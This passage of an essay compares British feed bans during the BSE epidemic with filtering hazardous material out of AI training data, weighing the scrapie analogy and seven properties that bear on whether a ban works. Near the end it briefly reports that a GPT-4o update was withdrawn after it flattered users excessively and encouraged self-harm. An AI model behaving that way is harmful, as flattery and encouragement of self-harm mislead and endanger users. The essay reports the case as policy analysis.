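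The results of filtering also vary with the subject, so the record of one cattle disease is not enough to predict which kinds of data a filter will work for. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give a model lasting protection. Removing niche scientific topics, or text that teaches simple tendencies such as toxicity, does not seem to. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a language model from OpenAI.

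### The comfort of scrapie

When BSE appeared, British officials themselves relied on a precedent, the related sheep disease scrapie. Scrapie was endemic in Britain, and nobody had found evidence that eating infected sheep harmed people. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone write in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that policymakers decided in 1987 that BSE was a harmless version of scrapie and held to this view as contrary evidence accumulated.

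*Argumentation in public health policy*, which discusses work by the linguist Louise Cummings, sets out the argument that BSE would not spread to people because it resembled scrapie in some ways and scrapie had not spread to them. The premises were plausible, but the resemblance did not extend to the property that mattered, the range of species the agent could infect. Experiments had already shown that this range was unpredictable once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species. So even if BSE had come from sheep, the safety of eating sheep was poor evidence that beef was safe.

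(It is not certain that BSE did come from sheep. The BSE Inquiry thought it implausible that an existing form of scrapie had caused the disease. In July 2001 a report by Gabriel Horn concluded that nobody could rule this out, according to The Scientist's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer*.)

The same comparison could support the opposite conclusion. In May 1988, a meeting that included senior government advisers drew an analogy with scrapie and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a related human disease, and concluded that BSE might spread to people. When an analogy supports both answers, further evidence is needed to settle the question.

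In 1989 a government committee on BSE research warned that control policy rested on "arguments-by-analogy". Officials had no experimental data on which cattle organs carried the agent, so they had to judge from related diseases. This worked fairly well for the brain and spinal cord, but it led them to greatly overestimate the infective dose.

From 1990, scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. Yet the ministry did not begin a crucial experiment until 1996, when it started feeding scrapie to cattle to see whether they developed BSE. In May 1990 the government's own advisers said that nobody could categorically rule out a risk to people. A month later, the agriculture minister told Parliament there was clear scientific evidence that British beef was perfectly safe. By early 2013 the human form of the disease had killed about 200 people worldwide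 (Aldy and Viscusi 2013, *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*).

The reassurance also weakened the controls. The ministry insisted that the ban on high-risk offal was not scientifically necessary. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that this made it hard to convince the industry that the rules mattered. When inspectors visited slaughterhouses unannounced in 1995, they found about 48 percent breaking the rules.

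An earlier analogy with scrapie had been much more productive because it led to an experiment, whereas the ministry used its analogy to reassure the public. In 1959 William Hadlow, an American veterinary pathologist, visited a London exhibition about kuru, a fatal disease of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. The photographs of diseased brain tissue closely resembled what he had seen in sheep with scrapie. He suggested trying to infect a primate with kuru, and by 1965 researchers had transmitted the disease to three chimpanzees.

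Cummings (2024), in *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, recounts the kuru research and defends some weak forms of argument as useful shortcuts when evidence is scarce and decisions are urgent. This defence of the scrapie analogy is reasonable for the first months after vets identified BSE, but less convincing for 1990, when the ministry had had more than three years to start the relevant experiments.

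### Historical analogies in AI governance

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies play a large part in developing AI, and that people disagree about its risks.

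Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It may provide concepts for describing a problem, or show why an approach failed. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rival countries are unlikely to accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI can also be informative.

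Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed caution that we can observe only one version of history. The feed bans allow more comparison because several governments tried different rules at different times, but these rules all dealt with one disease.

A stronger objection to the analogy is that feed is a physical product, while training data is not. Some researchers compare the chips used to train AI with uranium because both are physical inputs that governments may be able to control. According to Hatz, they think data and algorithms do not offer the same leverage. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and also found important differences between governing physical and nonphysical assets.

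*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects to biological comparisons in particular, partly because disease control has mandatory reporting standards and well-known bodies that receive the reports. This is a problem for the feed analogy because much of the evidence on the bans comes from official counts of sick cattle, and nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm that a model's knowledge has made possible.

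*Analysis of key AI analogies* argues that no precedent closely matches AI across more than 50 characteristics relevant to governance. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases where the choice of analogy affected policy. With so many available, someone who already favours a policy can probably find a precedent for it. It is safer to compare feed and data on the properties that affect whether a ban works.

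### Seven properties compared

| Property | Feed and cattle | Training data and models | Which is easier to manage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence in storage | Cattle soon eat most feed, but the agent survives in leftovers | Copies can last indefinitely | Feed, though a stored corpus can be searched again |
| Growth when recycled | The agent multiplies in each infected animal | Rare material tends to fade | Data, but a leaky filter does not end the problem |
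| Effect of dose | Most calves probably ate none of the agent | One model trains on everything the filter missed | Depends on the kind of data |
| Delay before harm appears | Years | Tests can reveal knowledge before release, but misuse may come later | Data |
| Available tests | None for the agent in feed or in apparently healthy live cattle | Searches of the corpus and tests of the model | Data |
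| Recall | Cattle have usually eaten the feed | Possible for hosted models, not for downloaded ones | Depends on how the developer releases the model |
| Spread of harm | Usually a few animals per farm | One model may have millions of users | Feed |

Cattle eat most of the contaminated feed, but leftovers can remain dangerous for years. Cummings reports that the scrapie agent can survive more than two years in formalin, a chemical used to preserve tissue. Land that has had no infected sheep for several years can still infect a new flock.

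Unlike feed, data doesn't decay, and sharing it creates another copy. After the 1988 ban, British exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community doubled, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989. These exports took the meal out of Britain but moved the hazard to other countries. When one team downloads another's contaminated dataset, both teams have it. But the owner can search stored data again with a better filter, as LAION did.

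A calf that ate a few milligrams of infected brain could grow into a cow whose whole brain was infected, and that brain might then go back into feed. Hazardous text does not multiply this way when a model trains on it, and models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose rare subjects.

BSE spread through feed made from infected cattle, so even a leaky feed ban could end the problem by making those cattle rarer. Hazardous pages don't depend on earlier models for their supply. This makes leftover data less dangerous, but it also means a leaky filter cannot end the problem. People keep writing hazardous pages, so a developer has to filter them out again for every new model.

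A smaller dose makes a calf less likely to develop BSE, but the disease is fatal whatever the dose. A model, by contrast, can learn part of a subject. After the British ban, most calves probably happened to eat none of the agent left in feed, whereas a model trains on all the hazardous material its filter missed.

How much a model learns from hazardous data left in its training set also depends on the model's size and the rest of the data, so developers can't use the results from cattle to decide how much is acceptable to leave in.

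**Delay.** Infected cattle looked healthy for years, and the people who ate them had no warning either. Aldy and Viscusi point out that people who have long eaten beef without apparent harm become confident that it is safe and are then slow to change their minds. Because the disease took years to appear, their experience was not good evidence of safety.

A developer can test what a model knows before releasing it, whereas British ministers had no such early check on their feed ban. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. That could be very expensive, but the developer would find out before the public used the model. However, testing what a model knows does not show who will misuse that knowledge, and harm from misuse could still appear long after release.

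Aldy and Viscusi describe how the lack of a BSE test for live cattle affected the whole supply chain. A slaughterhouse might not know whether its cattle had eaten infected feed, and a restaurant might not know whether its beef came from a slaughterhouse that had handled infected animals.

Developers are in a much better position because they can both search the corpus and test the finished model. A test may show that the model has learned from paraphrases the search missed, and a search may find hazardous documents on subjects the test did not cover. Neither check is complete, and a model that lacks hazardous knowledge when tested may still regain it with further training.

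A test is also less useful if only some people can run it. When the beef company Creekstone Farms wanted to test its own beef for BSE to satisfy foreign requirements, the US Department of Agriculture prohibited it from doing so, and the company's legal challenge failed. Similarly, developers who keep their training corpora private prevent outsiders from checking them.

**Recall.** Once cattle had eaten contaminated feed, the government could only remove the animals, and it did not know which were infected. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that eradicating BSE at the start would have meant slaughtering almost the entire British herd, costing around £12–15 billion.

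A company can withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers much more easily than one it has released for download. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

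**Spread of harm.** On most affected British farms, only a few cattle fell ill. A language model that learns something dangerous may make it available to millions of people. Most will never ask for it, but a single person could do great harm with it. A low rate of contamination is therefore less reassuring for a widely used model than for a herd of cattle.

Correcting one hosted model protects all its users, whereas to reduce contamination of feed, governments had to change practices at thousands of mills, renderers and farms. Supervising a few large AI developers should be easier, unless they release their models for download. Regulators would then also have to deal with everyone who modifies a copy.
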